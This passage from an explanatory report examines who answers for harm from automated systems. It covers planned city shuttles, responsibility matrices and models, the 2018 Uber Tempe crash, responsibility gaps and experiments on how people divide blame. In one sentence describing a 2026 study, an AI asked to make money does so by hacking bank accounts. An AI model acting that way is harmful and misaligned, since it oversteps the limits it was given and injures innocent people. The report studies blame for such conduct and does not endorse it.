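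Most of this scheme is not yet operating. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) describes them as a dedicated licensing route for services that carry passengers on public roads, so a British city could use them for shuttles. But the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the main scheme until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the statement in 2027. Consultation on the remaining rules should begin around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety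 standards proposed by the government*, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Until then, a permit holder still needs a contract to divide the duties, because it cannot rely on the Act's roles of self-driving entity and licensed operator to do so.

### Whether matrices improve outcomes

There is only indirect evidence that responsibility matrices prevent harm or make it easier to establish who must answer for it. *Designing Accountable Systems* states that RACI and similar tools do not build on a sophisticated body of scientific literature, and says their main value is in letting people express how they understand accountability in a given setting. Many AI governance frameworks recommend the format, but these recommendations don't show that it works.

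Research on role ambiguity, or uncertainty about what one's job requires, gives some support for using a responsibility matrix. Tubre and Collins pooled earlier studies in 2000 and found that people with more role ambiguity tended to perform somewhat worse. The correlation was about −0.21, which corresponds to roughly 4% of the variation in performance (0.21² = 0.044). This does not show that ambiguity caused the poorer work, since managers may give weak performers less guidance. Nor does it show that a matrix would have removed the ambiguity.

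Ververs and colleagues cite research that links role clarity to psychological safety, people's confidence that they can speak up without suffering for it. If a clear matrix has that effect, a supervisor may be more willing to report that he nearly approved an unsafe manoeuvre. They also cite a McKinsey study from August 2026 on productivity gains from coding agents. The organisations with the largest gains most often credited redesigned workflows and processes, which usually included new roles for developers. The study concerns productivity rather than injuries, and successful organisations may be better managed in other ways.

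The NHS has the longest experience of assigned safety roles in software, since its standards date from 2009. NHS England calls these standards instrumental in identifying and reducing risks to patients, but it is judging its own standards. They also require risk management and safety documentation, so any benefit might come from those rather than from naming a safety officer.

The operating company can at least test whether its own matrix works by running the incident rehearsal before and after introducing it, with a different event each time, and timing how long both companies take to stop automatic log deletion. A different shift could do the second rehearsal, to separate the effect of the matrix from that of practice. Stopping deletion after 10 minutes instead of 40 would preserve any log due to be deleted in between, though it would be little evidence that the matrix reduces injuries.

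## Checking the assignments against possible failures

Under the shuttle matrix, the safety director has to consult the maker's test lead before she approves a software update for road use. If she calls him before he has finished the dusk tests and then approves the update, she has still followed the matrix. Her row doesn't show what she needs from him, or what could happen on the road if she gets it too late.

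Ryan and colleagues designed their responsibility models, last updated in 2025, to find such weaknesses. The models are diagrams that link people, organisations and software to their tasks and to what each task produces.

### The parts of a responsibility model

Each statement in a model has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", with a label for the sense of responsibility (role, causal, legal or moral). An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and an asterisk marks anything an AI system does. For the shuttles, two such statements would be "the duty manager is role-responsible for installing release 5.2" and "the driving software is role-responsible for detecting cyclists*".

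The diagram also shows resources, such as a test report, a training database or a collision warning. A resource can connect people who never deal with each other, such as the safety director and the people who labelled the maker's training data.

Four kinds of line connect these elements:

- "responsible for", with the sense of responsibility
- "uses", as when the safety director uses the dusk test results
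- "subordinate to", as the supervisor is to the duty manager
- "association", for any looser link, such as the one between the test results and the safety case

In their 2024 version, Ryan and colleagues start with the people, software and information involved in daily operation and work back to the development tasks behind them. They want a team of specialists to do this, including machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers.

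The team first draws an initial model of the planned duties. It then makes one or more analysed models, marking a possible failure in each and working out how the responsibilities change. If the test lead leaves out the dusk tests, his role responsibility for testing may become causal responsibility for a collision, and he may also become morally answerable or legally liable for it. The software's role responsibility can only become causal responsibility. Someone who did the task properly may keep the role responsibility label even if the outcome was bad, which matters for a supervisor who was on duty during an accident but had no other connection to it.

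### Seven guidewords and one row

The team looks for failures by working through a list of guidewords. Safety engineers have long used such lists in hazard and operability studies. For example, "too much" might prompt them to ask what happens if a plant adds too much of a chemical. The 2024 version defines seven guidewords for tasks. The table shows each one applied to the row "put the update on the road".

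| Guideword | Possible failure | Change to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | The safety director reads the summary but not the dusk results | The test lead takes her through the results for each light condition |
| Misassigned | She cannot interpret the maker's statistics | An independent test engineer joins the row as someone she must consult |
| Overloaded | Four updates arrive in a week when she is also investigating an injury | The maker sends at most one update a week, except for urgent repairs |
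| Duplicated | The duty manager and the maker's remote service both install software, and the shuttles end up with different releases | Only the duty manager can start an installation |
| Missing | The maker changes a camera setting, and nobody treats it as an update | The row covers every change to software, settings or calibration |
| Early or late | The supervisor reads about the update at the end of his shift | No shuttle leaves the depot until he has confirmed that he has read the notice |
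| Incorrect | The duty manager installs a test version with a similar number | The log custodian compares the installed version with the approved one |

Some of these changes create new tasks, which can fail too. If the log custodian is off duty when the duty manager installs an update at night, nobody compares the versions until morning. The team therefore has to ask the same questions about the new tasks.

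Applying seven guidewords to eight rows produces 56 questions. A full matrix of 40 rows produces 280, which would take the team about 23 hours at five minutes each. The team should start with the rows where a failure could injure someone.

The team also has to trace each failure through the diagram to its effect on the road. For the November collision, the analysed model would lead from an insufficient approval to an incorrect classification of the cyclist* and then to a missing stop order. It would also show that no "uses" line connected the operating company to the dusk test results.

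### What happened in Tempe

Ryan and colleagues tried their method on the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing her bicycle across the street outside a crosswalk, according to KPBS (2019). The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

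The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own experimental driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) shortly before 10 p.m., with one safety driver on board. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
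| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path that crosses the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
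| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. So although it had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds, it could not use those positions to determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

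Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but the software didn't signal to her that the second had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as those limits allowed to make the impact less severe.

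The limits themselves were also too tight for this emergency. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. It therefore needed

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s

to reach its maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained when it recognised the emergency. The car could brake harder than that. Tempe police calculated that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². It was then doing 43 mph (19.3 m/s), roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. If full braking had taken hold after 0.3 seconds, 16.2 metres would have remained, and the speed at impact would have been about

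√(19.3² − 2 × 9 × 16.2) = 9.0 m/s

or 20 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph.

Volvo's automatic braking might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

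### The driver and the company

The safety driver had a clear view of Herzberg for at least the last 5.6 seconds. Video from inside the car shows the driver looking down for most of that time and looking up about one second before impact. She had looked down for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or 34% of the time. She told investigators that her phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

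The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to address their complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

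Uber could check whether its drivers were using their phones because a camera filmed each of them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. But managers seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this driver's videos.

In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber considered the new tablet simple enough for the driver to take over this task, and smaller crews let it run more cars. At the time of the crash, the testing division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

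Uber reversed several of these decisions before it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking switched on. The new software no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it had reduced its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

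### Who had to answer

In their analysed model, Ryan and colleagues mark the software's warning as late and give the software causal responsibility for it. The driver is morally answerable for monitoring insufficiently and intervening late, and criminally liable for endangerment, to which she pleaded guilty in 2023. Uber is morally answerable as an institution. The accident report names no individuals at the company, so the model cannot show which Uber managers should answer for which decisions.

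Uber's legal responsibility remains unknown. Prosecutors said in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. In their 2024 table of the accident's causes, Ryan and colleagues therefore list Uber's liability as "not tested" for the weak monitoring of drivers, the poor risk analysis, the disabled braking and the lack of a safety culture. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity, and add in the later version that a company may settle partly to avoid a precedent or to keep a court from examining how it works.

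The accident report could not fill this gap. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

### What a RACI table would have shown

Uber's testing division had no document assigning responsibility for assessing risks. Drawing up a RACI table would have revealed that gap, but most of the other weaknesses could have remained.

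| Weakness | Would a RACI table have exposed it? | Guideword that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assessed safety risks as a main job | Yes, because the company would have had to name someone | Missing |
| One driver took over the work of two people | Partly: both tasks would appear in one column, but not the attention they need | Overloaded |
| Arizona did not review test plans in advance | Only if the state had a column | Missing |
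| Managers rarely watched the driver videos | No, because the managers had the task | Insufficient |
| Volvo's automatic braking was off | Only if someone had listed the decision as a row | Missing |
| The software lost track of Herzberg's movement | No | Incorrect |
| The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | No, because the driver had the task of intervening | Late |

A row for "take over in an emergency", with the driver both responsible and accountable, would have met every RACI rule, but it would not have shown that she might get no useful warning. Unlike the shuttle supervisor, she was sitting in the car with a clear view and could have done the task. The assignment was still a poor one, because Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours and rarely checked whether she did.

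People who already know what went wrong matched the guidewords to the weaknesses here. A team at Uber in 2017 would have had to ask about a late alert without knowing that one would happen.

### A predictor for patients with diabetes

Ryan and colleagues also applied their method to a system still in development. The system is meant to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor would use the prediction as a second opinion during a consultation and could disagree with it.

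The training data come from ordinary patient records. Among the records that include information about deprivation, less deprived patients outnumber more deprived patients by 20 to one. About 15% of the data are missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the less deprived group.

A single accuracy figure could hide the effect of this imbalance. Suppose the predictor is right for 90% of the larger group but only 60% of the smaller one. Its overall accuracy would be

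(20 × 90 + 1 × 60) ÷ 21 = 88.6%

which looks almost as good as the result for the larger group. The developer should therefore report the accuracy for each group separately.

In the analysed model, a biased database leads to insufficient training, a wrong prediction and then an incorrect treatment decision by the doctor. Nobody in the model had the task of collecting data for the predictor. Clinic staff kept the records to care for their patients, and one missed test barely affects the database, so blaming a single clinician would be pointless.

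Ryan and colleagues respond by adding the task of compensating for bias and assigning it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values. This can't remove the bias completely, because estimates based mostly on better-off patients may be wrong for the others. The developer therefore also has to state the remaining risk in the safety case, so that regulators and doctors know what they are accepting.

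In the 2024 version, several of the proposed safeguards against wrong predictions rely on the doctor, who would have to consult the explanation, discuss the result with the patient and follow up later. Ryan and colleagues warn that these tasks could overload doctors and lengthen consultations, so that the predictor adds to the doctors' burden of risk. After finishing its analysis, a team should therefore count how many new tasks it has given to the person nearest the patient or the machine.

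### Control and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas developed, begins with a different question. It asks who can act on what, and what information comes back to them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it to AI under the name PHASE. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the part of the system over which the team has some control.
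2. Draw a diagram of the controllers and what they control, with control actions running down and feedback running up.
3. List the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those circumstances could arise, for example through missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the system.

In the shuttle service, the safety director controls which software the shuttles run and gets feedback from the weekly log search. The supervisor controls whether a stopped shuttle drives on and gets feedback from the cameras. His order to drive on is unsafe if someone is standing beside the shuttle or a passenger has not yet sat down. Withholding the order is unsafe if the shuttle is blocking a tram line.

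A full description of an unsafe action includes the controller, the action, what is wrong with it, the context and the hazard. One example is "the safety director approves an update while the shuttles run at dusk and the new release recognises cyclists poorly, so a shuttle may fail to give way". An engineer can turn this into a requirement that the director must not approve an update without test results from dusk.

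Applying the same approach to the Tempe crash reveals two control loops with broken feedback. Managers could retrain or dismiss drivers, but they rarely watched the videos that would have shown when this was needed. The driver could brake, but she got no signal while the software held off braking in case she braked first. A RACI table shows neither kind of feedback, but a responsibility model can include both as resources if someone thinks to add them.

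Rismani and colleagues found that an AI system's place in the control diagram can change. One of their three case studies is a system in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The doctors are supposed to make the decisions, but if a hospital requires them to follow the warnings, the software effectively controls the doctors. The shuttle supervisor could be in a similar position if his manager penalised every refusal. He would still be accountable (A) for letting a shuttle drive on, but the software's requests would determine what he did.

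The other case studies are a system that adjusts insulin doses without human approval and a set of tools that generate images from text. In all three, the analysis covered harms other than injury, such as loss of privacy, quality of life or creativity. A shuttle team using PHASE could therefore treat the loss of transport for care-home residents as something to prevent, even if nobody is hurt. PHASE also covers cases where retraining or wider use changes a system faster than its safeguards change, which conventional STPA does not usually consider.

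Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE can be used to trace a harm to the people who can mitigate it. Those people are not always the ones who must explain the harm or pay for it. The shuttle company could use the control diagram to find missing feedback and unsafe actions, then use a responsibility model to work out who would be accountable if either led to an injury.

### How far to trust the diagrams

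Both methods depend heavily on the judgement of the people using them. The two York versions describe the same accident, largely from the same sources, but reach different results. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues gave Uber only causal responsibility for its insufficient risk analysis, because commercial pressure might have made the failure involuntary. In the later version, the company is morally answerable, and its staff might offer the pressure as a justification. Herzberg does not appear in the 2024 diagrams, but the model analysed in the later version includes her as one of the causes. Ryan and colleagues leave clearer criteria for such decisions to future work.

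They also acknowledge that their analysis of Tempe relied on knowing what had happened. The diabetes example is a better test of foresight, but it isn't independent, because the team studied the gaps in the data before drawing the model. Nobody yet knows whether the model revealed the failures that will matter in practice.

Ryan and colleagues report that experts have responded positively to their method so far, but they have yet to run a formal study with safety practitioners or a trial on a real safety case. Rismani and colleagues base PHASE on their three case studies and a pilot study. Neither team has shown that organisations using its method have fewer accidents.

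The shuttle company can at least estimate how many failures its own analysis has missed, by having two teams work through the same rows separately. Suppose one team finds 24 credible failures, the other finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second team has then found 16 of the first team's 24, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all the failures, the total is about

24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

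The two lists together contain 28 failures, so about two are still missing. The estimate assumes the teams work independently and every failure is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from the same company will tend to overlook the same things, so at least one team should include a supervisor and someone who cycles along the route.

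## Judging whether the tools close the accountability gaps

The shuttles will probably injure someone eventually, however many failures the two teams find. The city will then need the right people to answer for the injury. That might not happen even if the supervisor's role, the log and the matrix have each passed inspection, because the matrix might name one person as responsible for a decision that another controls, and the log might cover neither of them. The city therefore has to test all three together, starting with what could be missing after an accident.

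### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four gaps with different causes:

- In a culpability gap, everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse, so it would be unfair to blame anyone. This is the responsibility gap in the narrow sense.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own actions to others. For example, a doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she doesn't understand the software behind it.
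- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, often because the people who made the important choices work for a private supplier.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. This gap can exist before anything goes wrong.

The November collision leaves no culpability gap, because the manager who released the update deserves blame. But nobody at the operating company can explain to the cyclist why the shuttle treated her as a fixed object. The city cannot explain to residents why it allowed the update on the road, since it never saw the test results. If the manager thought his job was to meet the release date and safety was someone else's job, there was an active responsibility gap before the shuttle left the depot.

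The table compares what each tool can and cannot do about each gap.

| Gap | Human control | Audit trail | Responsibility matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Can give people a fair chance to prevent harm, but not harm that nobody could foresee | Can establish what people knew and when, but not whether they deserve blame | Can establish who had the task, but not whether it was achievable |
| Moral accountability | Can keep someone involved who knows the system's limits, but cannot make its reasoning clear | Can supply facts for an explanation, but not a person's reasons | Can identify who should explain, but not give her the knowledge to do it |
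| Public accountability | Can let officials restrict the service, but not open the maker's files | Can give a court or regulator evidence, but not a right of access | Can include the city and the forum, but not bind a company that has not signed |
| Active responsibility | Can give people the means to prevent harm, but not the will | Can contain early warnings, but not ensure that anyone reads them | Can make duties clear in advance, but not supply time or motivation |

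Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting explainable software to close the gaps by itself. A few specialists may be able to explain a shuttle's behaviour weeks after an accident that nobody could have predicted. An explanation is also not always necessary. A manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, even if nobody can explain the particular manoeuvre.

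"Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" presents meaningful human control as the most promising way to address all four gaps. The theory's tracking condition widens the search for people who influenced the system, and its tracing condition guards against both scapegoating and impunity. However, Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the theory, and the paper outlines the approach without testing it.

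### When one tool is missing

Suppose three cities run the same shuttles, and each leaves out a different tool. In each city, a shuttle breaks a cyclist's leg at dusk.

In the first city, the supervisor is accountable for responding to an alarm that should give him ten seconds to act. He says the alarm never sounded, and the operating company says it did. He may have had real control, but the city has no usable records to prove it.

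The second case has good records but no responsibility matrix. The logs contain three weeks of late reclassifications, and either the maker or the operating company could have withdrawn the update on any evening in that period. Each assumed the other was reading the logs. Both hand over their files, but no individual has to explain why neither company withdrew the update.

In the third, the supervisor is accountable for preventing all collisions, although he must watch five shuttles without an alarm. The log proves that the shuttle approached the cyclist for four seconds and that the supervisor did not order a stop. He had no fair chance to prevent the injury, but good records make the case against him look stronger.

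The city can avoid all three failures by asking four questions about every decision that contributed to an accident. The answers below are for the November collision under the original arrangement, and they assume that the purchase contract gave the operating company no right to question the maker.

| Decision | Did a named person hold it? | Could that person have acted differently? | Can others check the record? | Can a forum demand an explanation? |
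|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the update | Yes, the maker's manager | Yes | No, the maker holds the test results | No, outside the maker |
| Put it on the road | No | No one to ask about | No | No |
| Watch the shuttle at the junction | Yes, the supervisor | Probably not | No, nobody recorded his screen | Yes, his employer |

A decision passes only if the answer to all four questions is yes, and none of these decisions passes. The supervisor had the least control over what happened, yet he is the only person whom people outside the manufacturer can question.

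The new contract and matrix would improve these answers, partly because the supervisor would no longer have to prevent collisions. But if the city removes that duty without making somebody answerable for the automatic brake that takes it over, the accountability gap will just move from the supervisor to the brake.

A decision must meet all four conditions to pass, so small weaknesses also compound. If each condition holds for 90% of decisions, independently of the others, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of decisions pass. The inspector should work back from real and staged accidents to find the decisions, because the matrix contains only those that someone thought of.

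### The moral crumple zone

The supervisor in the third city is in a moral crumple zone, because he absorbs the blame for behaviour he had limited control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) points out that blaming a person in this position also protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that contributed to the accident, but within two weeks of the accident the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a headline.

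In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them on other aircraft.

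Elish traces part of this pattern to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the aircraft then crashes, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. A shuttle contract would create the same problem if it counted the software as working whenever it had sent the supervisor an alarm.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

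She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, for example, news coverage turned to the safety driver soon after video of her looking down appeared. The city should avoid publishing the supervisor's video until investigators have a timeline that includes the software and the decisions behind it.

Elish chose her accidents to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. The operators in both accidents also made serious mistakes. Experiments with invented accidents can better test whether people blame the human even without a particular reason.

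### How people divide blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. The description gave no clear reason to hold either member responsible. Participants rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100, sometimes imagining themselves in that role.

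| Participants in the study | Person judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 602 | Someone else, serious harm | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 602 (same study) | Someone else, minor harm | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 601 | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 601 (same study) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

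In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as less free to act on its own, so they look to the human for the decision. The results are impressively consistent, but all four studies used bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them (publicly commit to an analysis in advance).

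Other comparisons give the opposite result. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants judged the AI more severely than the user. They also rated whether each could have foreseen the outcome, giving the AI an average of 67.9 and the user 38.1. But in this scenario the AI had clearly done something wrong, and the user's request was innocent.

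That difference may matter more than whether the actor is a machine. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whichever actor had broken a norm, human or machine. Blaming one also reduced the blame they gave the other. The studies compared only humans and machines, but if a similar trade-off applies to organisations, focusing early on the supervisor could lead people to blame the maker less.

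Studies of driving also disagree. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made a mistake in a shared car. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers across the situations they tested. According to ioplus' *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, researchers in Delft found that people put most of the blame on the human driver of a partially automated car even when the driver could not reasonably have avoided the crash. The researchers argue that distraction should reduce a driver's blame because nobody can stay vigilant all the time, The Psychologist reports, but participants tended to treat it as a reason for more blame.

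Supervisors might not shift responsibility to the developer when a system restricts their choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people oversaw an AI while a support system left them six, four, two or just one possible intervention. The number of options did not affect how responsible they considered the AI or its developer. A supervisor's statement after an accident is therefore weak evidence of how much choice the supervisor had.

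Because software cannot be liable, a court has to divide any blame for harm it causes among people and organisations. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes in a preregistered experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. They first divided fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after being told that an AI cannot bear legal fault.

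In the first round, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. When they had to remove the AI's share, blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the affected judgements, depending on how the movement is calculated. Suppose a juror first gives the company 50% of the blame, the user and victim together 30%, and the AI 20%. She then gives the company 65% and the other two 35%. The user and victim have gained five points, but dividing the AI's share in proportion to the original shares would have given them 37.5%, so by that measure they have gained nothing.

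The experiment used cases about generative AI rather than vehicles, and the participants did not deliberate together as a real jury would. It still gives the city a good reason not to accept "the software was 40% responsible" as a finding. The investigator should instead identify the decisions that produced the failure, such as releasing the update, before anyone divides the 40% among the remaining parties.

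### How far organisations use the tools

It is easier to count the organisations that have the right documents than to judge whether those documents would work after an accident. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) reports that only 25.6% of digital technologies in NHS organisations were fully assured. The figure comes from *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues), where it has a different meaning.

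In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. They counted a technology as fully assured if it had safety documents from both the manufacturer, under DCB0129, and the organisation using it, under DCB0160. In the 147 organisations for which they could calculate a percentage, the median share of technologies fully assured was 25.6%. Those organisations had 9,292 technologies in total, of which only 1,612 (17.3%) were fully assured.

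Three invented hospitals show how the two figures can differ:

| Hospital | Technologies | Fully assured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| C | 170 | 17 | 10% |
| All three | 200 | 28 | 14% |

At the median hospital, 25% of technologies are fully assured, but the figure across all the hospitals is only 14%, because most of the technologies are in the hospital with the lowest rate.

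About 70% of the technologies had neither document. Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for everything they used, including one with 50 technologies, so compliance is possible at a moderate scale. The survey covered all digital health technologies, not only AI, and relied on self-reported data. Some organisations counted only their main record systems, while others listed more than 1,000 technologies. Oskrochi and colleagues did not check the quality of the documents, so a copied template would count as assurance. Two of them sell clinical safety services, and a finding of poor compliance could increase demand for those services.

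A follow-up, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, helps to explain the low rates. NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The original survey found an average of about 107 technologies per trust. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, each technology gets

1.3 × 220 ÷ 107 = 2.7 days

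of an officer's time a year. Even that may be too high, because many officers have other duties, and 11 organisations had given the role to a senior leader. The follow-up also found poor understanding of the standards and weak oversight. A trust like this could fill every box in a responsibility matrix with the name of an officer who has no time to do the work.

These figures measure compliance with two safety standards in one country's health service. They do not show how many organisations test their supervisors, keep usable logs or give accountable people real authority. The Uber, Tesla and Cruise cases became public after serious accidents, so they reveal little about how common good arrangements are in transport.

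### Whether every harm needs someone to blame

Even a city that uses all three tools well may face an accident for which blaming anyone would be unfair. The philosopher Robert Sparrow treated that possibility as a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
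2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the weapon's limits and could not predict what it would do.
3. The commander cannot, if the weapon chose the target itself.
4. The weapon cannot, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

The second and third premises are too strong if they cover everyone who deploys an unpredictable system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a properly trained commander who deploys a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians. The same reasoning applies to the manager who knew about the dusk results. It applies less strongly to a safety director who had sound tests, kept to the tests' limits and still met a failure nobody could have expected.

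For that remaining case, Simpson and Müller (2016) reject the first premise. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous systems on similar terms, provided they reduce overall risk and minimise the risk to each person, with a failure rate as low as technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that this standard leaves too much to engineers. Specialists may sincerely believe they did all they could when a well-informed outsider would disagree. For this reason, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases. The shuttle contract partly meets the objection, because the city sets the pass marks and someone other than the maker chooses the test scenes. The contract still needs people with enough expertise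 to question the maker's claim that a lower failure rate is impossible.

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a special responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technological actor. People can hold a harmful machine responsible partly by correcting or restricting it, for example. But withdrawing release 5.2 would not explain why the manager released it, so holding the machine responsible cannot replace holding the manager responsible.

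In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they matter. The shuttle example illustrates part of the answer to the first question. A gap is plausible when a failure was unforeseeable despite careful testing, but not when a manager ignored a warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps matter because people who can routinely excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and because victims may go uncompensated. These are reasons to look for the people at fault, but not to blame someone who took every reasonable precaution.

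Part of the disagreement is about the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept defective and separates problems of knowledge from problems of misplaced control. For the shuttle company, better records might solve the first kind, but the second would require giving someone else the power to stop the service. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the dispute to a much older one about how much weight resentment and similar attitudes should have in a theory of responsibility, a question that more data about shuttle accidents will not settle.

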